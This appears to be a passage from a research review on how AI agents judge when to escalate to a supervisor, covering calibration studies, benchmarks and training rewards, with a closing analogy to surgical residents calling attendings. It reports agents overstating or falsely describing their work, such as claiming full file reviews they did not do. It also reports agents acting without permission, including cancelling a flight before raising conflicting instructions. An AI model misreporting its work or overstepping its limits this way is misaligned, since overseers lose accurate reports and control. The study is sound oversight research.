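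Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute for an agent. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such measures, using eight complete runs per question, but left them out of its early-warning tests because they need finished answers. Even at the end of a run, the confidence a model stated in a single run ranked successes and failures better than these measures did on two sets of web-research questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a form of semantic entropy did better than stated confidence for both models tested, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82 against 0.76 and 0.74.

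A probe avoids the extra runs. It is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict failure from the model's internal activations. Shaikh describes a type that estimates semantic entropy from a single pass through the model and lists it as a candidate signal, though the MBPP experiment did not include it. Like semantic entropy itself, such a probe would miss consistent mistakes, because it learns to predict disagreement between runs and a consistent mistake produces none. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

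### Stated confidence on long tasks

Any model can output a probability of success, so this signal can be used where the others are unavailable. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large software changes. For each of three models, a second copy estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch.

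| Model | Actual success | Predicted after seeing the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models' predicted chances of success were far too high, and predictions made after the work barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Predictions made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better, although 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes a model more confident. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and warned that the exact name of a browser setting was hard to know. After seeing the patch, the same model raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

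Estimates made during the work were no more useful for deciding when to call the supervisor. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell on both successful and failed tasks. Calling whenever the estimate dropped below a threshold would therefore have triggered many late calls on tasks that were going well. Gemini was an exception. Its estimates became better at distinguishing successes from failures as the work went on, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

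Telling the model to look for bugs before judging the patch reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell by the same amount on good and bad patches, and a developer could get that effect with less compute by rescaling the estimates. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, though the sample was again too small to be sure.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them after every tool call how confident they were of succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. At first their confidence rose mainly on tasks they went on to solve, which made them better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success, but it later rose on the tasks they failed too. Only four of the ten models,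 all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better after submitting an answer than at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Claude's confidence rose in this study but fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The studies used different Claude models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues prompted a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rose or fell may depend more on how the question was asked than on how the work was going.

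Experiencing failure can correct a model's overall confidence without improving how it ranks tasks by its chance of success. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks. After a few contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half of them, which raised its profits, but it got no better at telling which ones it could solve.

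Research tasks show a different pattern. Li and colleagues had five open models state their confidence at every step while searching the web or answering expert-level questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any token-probability measure exceeded 0.60, and combining the measures did not help. The models were also badly overconfident at that point, stating an average confidence of 77% but succeeding 31% of the time.

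Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5. In one run, the executor was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when the last of them led to the right man. A threshold of 60% would have triggered a call to the supervisor just as the executor solved the problem by itself.

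Outcomes were more predictable in command-line work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, confidence measured halfway through a task had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that changes files can't abandon a bad approach as easily as one that only reads web pages, so early trouble is more likely to last. Kaddour and colleagues' weaker results on software bugs suggest that this doesn't hold for all coding.

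For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end and restarting if confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than intervening during the run. Their mid-run intervention had the same model stop and rethink, so the comparison doesn't show whether calling a stronger model early would be worthwhile. Restarting also suits tasks that have no lasting effects. An executor that might write wrong dates to a database needs an earlier warning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that confidence at the final step comes too late, and that confidence in each step is a poor substitute. An agent that is right 98% of the time at each of 40 steps, with independent errors, gets through all of them only 45% of the time.

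### Training a model to predict the outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to estimate more accurately, at each step, how likely it was to fail. The training reward used the Brier score to compare each estimate with the final outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

Part of that gain is less useful than it looks, because failed runs tend to be long, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure whatever the agent is doing. A predictor that used only the step number and the output length matched or beat the trained model in two of the three environments. To separate these effects, Hathidara trained the model on live runs in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and compared several attempts at the same task. The model learned to recognise from its first step which tasks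 it was likely to fail, but it did not become measurably better at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. In a second environment, TextWorld, it did improve at this in the first three steps.

An executor that can recognize hard tasks at the start can do a router's job. It also has to notice when its current attempt has gone wrong if it is to call the supervisor at the right moment partway through a task, and training improved that ability much less.

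Training also made token entropy a less reliable signal. Before training, entropy predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in all three environments. Training made the model much more certain in its choice of tokens, and entropy fell about sixfold. In TextWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, entropy was then lowest on the steps of failing runs, so low entropy had become a warning sign. A developer who sets a threshold on entropy has to recheck it whenever the model changes.

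### Progress reports in AgentCollab

A progress report covers less than a prediction of success, since it concerns only whether the latest steps have moved the task forward. Gao and colleagues use such reports to trigger temporary handovers in AgentCollab. A run goes like this:

1. The large model takes the first few steps and plans the task.
2. The small model takes over and does the reasoning, searches and other tool calls.
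3. At each step, the small model summarises what has changed, writes a sentence or two on whether this is significant progress, and ends with TRUE or FALSE.
4. After TRUE, the small model continues. After FALSE, the large model takes control and reviews the work so far.
5. The large model reports on its own steps in the same way. Control returns to the small model once the large one reports progress or has used up its allowance.

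Gao and colleagues tried the method in two agent systems, DDV2 (7B and 38B models) and WebSailor (7B and 32B). They set the allowance at two steps, plus two more for each consecutive report of no progress, up to a cap.

| System and task | Small model alone | Large model alone | AgentCollab | Speed compared with large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDV2, Chinese web research | 18.3% | 34.6% | 33.9% | 1.36× |
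| DDV2, mathematics | 8.0% | 23.3% | 21.1% | 2.31× |
| DDV2, long-form writing (score) | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 2.43× |
| WebSailor, Chinese web research | 14.2% | 25.5% | 22.5% | 1.50× |
| WebSailor, mathematics | 11.3% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 1.29× |

On web research with DDV2, AgentCollab closed almost all of the gap between the models. Choosing a model at random at each step reached only 22.3%, so the gain did not come only from giving the large model some of the work. The large model probably still did a substantial share, since the model in control changed between 45% of consecutive steps, so an average turn lasted just over two steps.

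These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found mid-run confidence nearly useless on the same set of Chinese web-research questions. The difference may be that a false alarm does little harm in AgentCollab, where a mistaken report of no progress uses a few steps of the large model's time before the small model carries on. A permanent handover would need a much more reliable signal.

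Gao and colleagues found that about 3% of progress checks in DDV2 and 7% in WebSailor wrongly reported progress. By their manual count, the models corrected more than 95% of these misjudgements at the next step. When the small model in DDV2 checked its progress only every fifth step, accuracy on web research fell from 33.9% to 31.8% and the run was only slightly faster.

The method depends on the executor being good enough to use it. When Gao and colleagues paired a 3B model with the 32B model in WebSailor, accuracy was 12.8%, compared with 22.5% with the 7B executor. This pair had the largest gap between models that they tested, so the result doesn't fit their conclusion that collaboration works better when the gap is larger. Perhaps the 3B model often failed to notice that it was stuck, or couldn't build on the large model's work.

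A progress report can also be accurate about each step but fail to show that the run is heading for a wrong answer. On the invoice bug, the small model finds the formatting function, changes it and sees the right date on the export. It could reasonably report progress after each step.

### Confident errors in finished work

Current coding agents often make this kind of mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten of them chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents weren't told whether their work was correct and decided for themselves when a request was finished. They tended to submit once their own tests had passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, ended with a fully working project in 67% of attempts, and the average was 51%. Requests that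 started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

Cuadron and Gupta also had models review finished implementations without knowing who had written them. The five models in their follow-up tests, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, gave the right verdict 53% of the time. An executor with that accuracy gains almost nothing by checking its work again before deciding whether to call the supervisor.

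*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that evidence-gathering tools make agents overconfident, while verification tools can reduce this overconfidence. But a test written by the executor can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. In the invoice case, such a test would check the date on the export and pass.

Agents often pass a narrow check and then claim more than it shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69.3% of its total, as overstating what the agent had achieved. In 56 of them, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported that it was done.

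Some reports are wrong even about what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their working memory. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those runs, its report either claimed a full review or did not mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

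The transcript already showed which files an agent had opened, so software could have caught false claims of coverage by comparing them with the transcript. Errors in the code itself are harder to find that way. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair attempt, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

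## How readily models escalate, and what prompting and training change

Two executors can have the same overall task score and still differ in how often they ask for help. In *NFTBench* (2026), a set of 213 tasks about NFTs (blockchain records of ownership), Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each solved 194. On the 13 tasks labelled CLARIFY, which call for a question before any action, Opus succeeded 11 times and DeepSeek 6 times, though 13 tasks are too few to rank the two models.

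A model that rarely escalates may overrate its own answers, or it may be willing to risk an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed their experiments to distinguish between these two explanations.

### Measuring willingness separately from belief

They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on predicting real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a side check. The six models tested on it escalated 68% to 98% of the dilemmas.

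Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model received an accuracy signal, which was a simple decision tree's result for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made its prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second turn, it saw that prediction again and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a person. Because of the signal, the model didn't have to rely on its own view of its ability, so any remaining difference between models should mostly reflect how much risk they accept.

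To estimate each model's implicit threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different levels of signalled accuracy. The threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%, so a model with a higher threshold escalates more often. For example, if a model escalates 80% of cases when the signalled accuracy is 60%, and 20% of cases when it is 90%, its threshold is 75%.

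The last column below gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold under the simple rule for a supervisor who is always right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 calls |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 calls |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 calls |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 calls |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 calls |
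| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The models' average accuracy on these tasks was between 75% and 80%, so ability explains little of this spread. Size doesn't explain it either, because the larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. For the last two models in the table, the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. A developer who only replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an executor that behaves as if errors mattered one-fifth as much.

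A single threshold doesn't show how sharply a model's escalation rate changes with the signal. A model whose rate drifts from 55% to 45% could have the same threshold as one that switches from always escalating to never escalating. Some of the measured curves also rise where they should fall. The signal gives the decision tree's accuracy, so a model that was right to rely on its own prediction over the tree's would appear to escalate too rarely.

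The same line gives an estimate of how accurate the model takes itself to be when it has no signal. If the model in the example escalates 40% of cases without a signal, the same rate as at a signalled accuracy of 80%, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take 80% as its estimate of its own accuracy. They compared these estimates with actual accuracy for 304 combinations of model and condition, and found overconfidence in 201 (66%). This method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, and not its willingness to escalate at a given estimate, which is hard to check.

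A model can estimate its accuracy well on average and still be far off on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by 38 percentage points on one group of loan decisions and overestimated itself by 27 on one group of Wikipedia comments. Moving its threshold would not fix both errors, because the model should escalate less often on the loan decisions and more often on the comments.

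### Stating the costs and allowing reasoning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to get two of the models to escalate at a chosen threshold. They told the models that implementing a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. Separately, they let the models reason at length before answering. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the signalled accuracy was below 75% and went ahead when it was above.

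| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because they hadn't been told the costs that the scoring assumed. How much they changed once they knew the costs is more important. Telling Qwen the costs without letting it reason hardly changed its behaviour. Letting it reason without knowing the costs made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its decisions about escalation got no better. Those decisions improved only when it knew the costs and could reason about them.

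GPT-5-mini made some use of the costs even at its lowest reasoning setting, which still allows a little reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. The gains from combining the two changes, 17 points for Qwen and 22 for GPT-5-mini, are large enough to take seriously.

Developers can try this easily. An instruction to "ask when unsure" leaves the model to choose its own threshold, which could be anywhere in the range shown in the table above. Stating how bad an error is relative to a call at least gives the model something to calculate with. But the calculation also requires the chance of success, which the prompt supplied here. A coding agent looking at the invoice bug has no decision tree from which to learn that 60% of diagnoses like this one are right.

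### What fine-tuning taught

The fine-tuning experiment shows how important that number is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. Each calculation started with the accuracy from the signal, subtracted it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of one call.

The training used three of the datasets, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards the model made the right choice 100% of the time in almost every test, and its lowest result was 98.3%. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general procedure.

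When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal, the score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested, hotels and loans. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy it needed, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model decides, because at extreme cost ratios almost any accuracy estimate leads to the right choice. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% but it invents a figure of 80%. If an error costs as much as 20 calls to the supervisor, the expected cost of going ahead is 7 calls at the true accuracy and 4 at the invented one. Both exceed the cost of one call, so the model rightly escalates. If an error costs 2 calls, the expected costs are 0.7 and 0.4, and the model rightly goes ahead. If an error costs 4 calls, they are 1.4 and 0.8, so the model goes ahead when it should have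 called. At that ratio, correct choices fell to between 48% and 68%. An invented accuracy above 75% always leads the model to go ahead at this ratio, so nearly all of the wrong choices must have been failures to escalate.

The training taught the model how to calculate whether to escalate, but nothing about its own abilities. This is still useful, because a developer could get an estimate of the model's ability from another source, such as Shaikh's regression on token probabilities or the model's record on similar tasks. Without such a source, a calculation based on an invented number may be worse than no calculation, because it would make the model appear to have weighed the risk.

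### Deciding in a test and deciding at work

In these experiments, the model is asked directly, in a separate turn, to choose between two options. A working agent isn't asked and has to interrupt its own work to escalate. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that models do this much less often than their answers to direct questions suggest.

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios in which an agent may need the user's permission. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy up generated files, and the agent could either move a thumbnail to the trash or delete it permanently. Ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. They then had to carry out 48 of the scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools that included a way to ask the user.

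Every model asked less often when doing the work than when acting as a judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 40.0% to 6.7%. As a judge, Flash-Lite had been the model least likely to act where human annotators would have held back. Pochampally acknowledges that the two settings differ in several ways. In the working version, the model had to come up with the action itself, and nothing in the prompt mentioned permission. Most agents also work this way in practice, so I expect the thresholds DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured to overstate how often the same models would escalate on their own initiative.

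The wording of the question matters too. When Pochampally posed the same decisions in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and by at most 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. The decision rule also requires models to become more careful as the stakes rise, and models differed in whether they did. Flash-Lite's behaviour didn't change in any of the paired scenarios that tested this. Ambiguity seems to be the main difficulty, since the three models that Pochampally tested on explicit written policies followed them 97% to 100% of the time.

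Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested a wider range of reasons to stop. They built 263 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair identical except for a flaw in one. The agent should complete the sound task and refuse or ask for clarification on the flawed one. A pair counts as right only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops gets none right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones.

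For a given model, success on the sound version of a task had almost no correlation with stopping correctly on the flawed version (−0.10 on average). Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping. A developer who upgrades the executor therefore can't assume that the new model will call the supervisor at better moments.

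Performance varied widely with the kind of flaw, from a high of 67% of pairs right when models lacked a tool the task needed to a low of 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the flaw emerged only during the work, the agent had already received the tool result that revealed it. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, when calling a supervisor could no longer save the reservation.

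### Asking for missing information

An executor may also need help with a task well within its ability because it lacks a fact that only someone else knows. For example, if nobody has specified which time zone exported invoices should use, a stronger model can't work it out from the code either. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps.

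One study used 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of necessary information removed, blurred or contradicted. The agent could question another language model playing a person, which supplied a missing piece only when asked about it specifically. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions from the task description alone.

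Trinh and colleagues measured recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a real gap. The results below are for the database tasks, and a task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Completed with all information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
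| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model completed more than 9.4% of the software tasks when it had to ask for missing information, and none found more than 36.2% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with a plausible default instead of noticing that something is missing.

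Completion rate is a strict measure because the agent has to find every gap. If it has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps independently, it finds all four only 14% of the time. But the models also failed in different ways: the GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude often did. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better calibration might help the GPT models, but Claude needed to act on the doubt it already had.

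Newer models score far higher. In early December 2026, the public ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The ranking doesn't label its metric, but the older GPT models' scores are close to their earlier completion rates. Opus 4.6's score rose from 24% in the original paper to 38% in the ranking without explanation, so comparisons within the current list are safer than comparisons with the paper.

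If the ranking measures completion, the leading models must now find most of the gaps, because they can't finish the tasks otherwise. But a completion rate doesn't count unnecessary questions, so some of the improvement could come from asking more about everything. Current models also still make confident errors. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a test of questions about company knowledge, four agents built on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra never abstained on the two hardest questions. One of the Fable agents answered correctly in 18 of its 24 runs, and all six failures were on those two questions.

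### Rewarding well-timed calls

Reinforcement learning runs a model on many tasks, scores each run and makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely. The scoring rule, or reward, therefore sets an escalation threshold, whether or not the developer has worked out what that threshold is.

Rewarding a model only for the right final answer doesn't penalize it for calling a supervisor. Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, warn that this can lead a model to call too often, and *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a Microsoft AI paper on tool use, gives some evidence of this. Its method adds a critic that learns from the model's own runs which questions the model can answer from memory. On questions it could answer unaided, a 7B model with the critic used its tools 53% less often and was 9.8 points more accurate than a comparison model trained on final answers. Tool calls differ somewhat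 from calls to a supervisor, but assigning credit is difficult for the same reason, because a single score at the end of a successful run doesn't show which calls helped.

Kim and colleagues directly rewarded a small Qwen model's decisions about whether to call a stronger advisor. Before training, the model tended to call less often on harder mathematics problems, with a correlation of −0.32 between difficulty and calling. They had the model attempt each training problem 16 times without help. If it succeeded 12 times or fewer, they rewarded it for calling, and otherwise they rewarded it for continuing alone. This sets the escalation threshold at a 75% success rate without help, and a developer can adjust it by changing the cutoff of 12 successes.

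After training, the correlation was 0.75. The model called the supervisor on 20% of problems in MATH500, a set of mixed difficulty, and on 85% of the much harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also tended to call earlier on harder mathematics problems, although the reward did not depend on timing. This is about the clearest evidence that training can teach a model to call when it needs help. However, the reward ignores the supervisor's ability. It treats a problem that neither model can solve as one that needs a call, so the method would teach an executor to waste calls on such problems.

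Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RelayLLM*, tried to allow for this. Their small model can hand over to a large one for a chosen number of tokens and then continue by itself. In training, they compared several attempts at the same problem:

- If any attempt succeeded without help, unaided successes earned a bonus.
- If only attempts with help succeeded, attempts that hadn't called lost a point.
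- If every attempt failed, those that had called earned a small reward, which grew with the large model's share of the text.

The last rule rewards even calls that fail. Huang and colleagues limited this problem by training only on problems that the large model could solve at least half of the time, so most failed calls might have succeeded.

With this reward, a 1.7B model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 49.5%, with the large model writing 1.07% of the tokens. A simpler reward, one point for a right answer minus the large model's share of the tokens, reached 49.3% with the large model writing 0.43%. The more elaborate reward more than doubled the large model's share but added only 0.2 points, which suggests much of the extra help was unnecessary. Better calls don't account for all of the improvement, since ordinary reinforcement learning without any help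 raised accuracy to 44.1%.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32B Qwen model to ask about missing information. The reward added 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end added the fraction of gaps the model had found. In a task with four gaps, a useful question is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance that a question addresses a gap is above about 15%, so a model can ask about five useless questions for every useful one and still gain. Precision and recall both improved on the held-out tasks, although this reward could easily have produced a model that asks about everything. Training on database tasks also improved asking on software tasks, and vice versa. With only 30 held-out tasks of each kind, the size of these gains is uncertain.

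A reward can also be biased towards silence. *PACT* (2026), which trains robots to ask the people they assist, gives 1 point for correctly staying silent and 1 − c for asking a needed question, where c is the penalty for asking. Failing to ask a needed question scores −1, which the paper describes as a strong penalty, and asking an unnecessary one scores −c, which it describes as a mild one.

Let p be the chance that the robot needs to ask. Asking earns p − c on average and staying silent earns 1 − 2p, so asking pays only when

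p > (1 + c)/3

Even when asking carries no penalty (c = 0), the robot earns more by asking only if the chance that it needs help is above one third. At a 30% chance, asking earns 0.3 on average and silence earns 0.4. This is because correct silence earns a point, which the robot loses by asking unnecessarily, in addition to any penalty for asking. Under the decision rule, a penalty-free call to a reliable supervisor is worth making if there is any chance of an error, so a robot that learned this reward perfectly would miss some calls worth making.

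## Why residents do not call their attending physicians

Residents can also have an incentive not to call, because managing patients alone shows progress towards independent practice. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) counted missed calls using a list of critical patient events. Researchers picked surgical services at random in four teaching hospitals and asked the residents which of these events had happened and what contact with the attending surgeon had followed.

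The residents described 80 critical events and had not told an attending about 26 of them. In 61 of the 80, they thought safe care didn't require a call. Yet 18 of the 54 discussions with attendings changed the patient's treatment. Residents said every attending they contacted had been receptive, including those covering for a colleague.

The Harvard researchers conclude that the failures seem to come more from residents' views of what is necessary than from attendings' unwillingness to be called. A summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, adds that the residents reported no barriers to calling. If so, most of the residents who didn't call had looked at the patient and decided that their plan was adequate, rather than hiding a doubt. They couldn't tell from their own reasoning whether the attending would have changed the plan. The small model with the invoice bug likewise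 couldn't tell whether a supervisor would have changed its plan.

The totals also fit a more favourable view of the residents' judgement. They saw no need for a call in 61 events but skipped the call in only 26, so they must have made at least 35 calls they thought unnecessary. That leaves at most 19 discussions where they saw a need, and all 18 changes to plans could have come from those 19. In that case, the residents could tell almost perfectly when they needed the attending. If changes were instead equally likely in all 54 discussions, about 12 of those 35 calls changed the plan. At the same rate, attendings would have changed about 9 of the 26 plans that residents did not discuss with them.

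Even if the counts are read in the residents' favour, a one-in-three rate of changes is high. Under the simple decision rule, a call with a one-in-three chance of correcting the plan is justified if the benefit of the correction is more than three times the burden of a call. A few minutes of a surgeon's time is a small burden by that measure, provided that the surgeon's changes are improvements, which the counts can't establish. The residents were also judging only whether a call was necessary for safety. A call that isn't can still lead to a better plan, so a resident may judge the danger correctly but call too rarely.

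The researchers also studied weekends, when they interviewed randomly chosen patients and read their charts. Attendings visited their patients on 42% of the days sampled, and 21% of the time they had not visited for two days or more. When they did visit, they changed the resident's plan 46% of the time. These changes didn't depend on a resident deciding to call, although attendings may have visited the sickest patients first. Senior residents reported that 16% of the time they had not discussed their patients with the attending. This share differed sharply between services, which suggests that local habits matter as well as individual judgement.

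Malpractice claims show the harm that can follow a missed call. CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm*, a set of guidelines from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, cites communication failures in 70% of surgery-related malpractice cases. When the chiefs of surgery examined these failures, they mainly found that attendings hadn't always known about changes in their patients' condition. Residents who should have called had delayed or decided not to.

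Myers, Gartland and colleagues (2019), in *An examination of medical malpractice claims involving physician trainees*, found that claims involving trainees often concerned procedures and inadequate supervision. Only 581 of more than 30,000 claims came from teaching hospitals and involved a trainee, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Study provides insight into malpractice risk for physicians in training* (2019). *ED a high risk setting for physician trainees* reports that inadequate supervision contributed to 24% of the 581 claims, and that 74% of those concerned procedures. But claims can't show how often residents fail to call, because a claim requires an injury and a patient who seeks compensation, which excludes missed calls that did no harm. Inadequate supervision can also mean that the attending knew about the patient and stayed away.

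### Noticing: errors without doubt

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States each diagnosed eight written cases. Afterwards, they rated their confidence in each diagnosis and said whether they had wanted more resources. On a scale of 0 to 100, they were about 12 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

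That difference in confidence had little effect on their requests. They wanted more resources for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The question covered resources in general, so these aren't rates of calling a supervisor. But asking for a resource in a computer test doesn't require an awkward phone call at night, so reluctance to disturb an attending is unlikely to explain why they wanted nothing more in about a third of the cases they got wrong.

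Residents' average confidence also explained only about 3% of the variation in their average accuracy. An attending who used confidence to decide which residents to watch would therefore do little better than choosing at random.

Residents can be underconfident on average and still make confident errors. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, anaesthesiology residents answered 81% of 13 questions correctly but expressed confidence in only 64% of their answers. Even so, 9% of the confident answers were wrong, and half of the residents gave at least one confident wrong answer.

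If these residents had asked a supervisor about every answer they weren't confident in, they would have asked 959 questions and caught about 352 of their 510 or so errors, or 69%. They would have missed the other 158 because they had no doubts about those answers. Well over half of the questions would only have confirmed a correct answer. Work on a ward is harder to score than a questionnaire. There, a patient who gets worse may alert the resident to a mistake, but by then the call may be late.

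### Judging: what merits a call

Residents and attendings can disagree about whether a patient's condition merits a call, even when they agree on what is happening. Loo and colleagues described six situations to 79 residents and 35 attendings in one internal medicine programme and asked when the resident should call during the night. In five of the six, attendings wanted calls more often than residents said they would make them. When a patient had an unexpected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and needed a chest tube, 85% of attendings wanted a call, but only 31% of residents said they would make one.

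The resident in that situation has noticed the problem and is already arranging the chest tube. The disagreement is about when to call the attending. The size of this disagreement is uncertain, because only 43% of the attendings took part and those who did may have been unusually interested in supervision. Attendings at a daytime meeting may also want more calls than they would welcome at three in the morning.

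Surgeons also agree on few situations in which a resident should call the attending. Silverman and colleagues gave 16 residents and 16 attendings a list of 34 circumstances. The only two for which all 32 agreed that the resident should speak to the attending directly were cardiopulmonary arrest and death, and by then the attending's advice can change much less.

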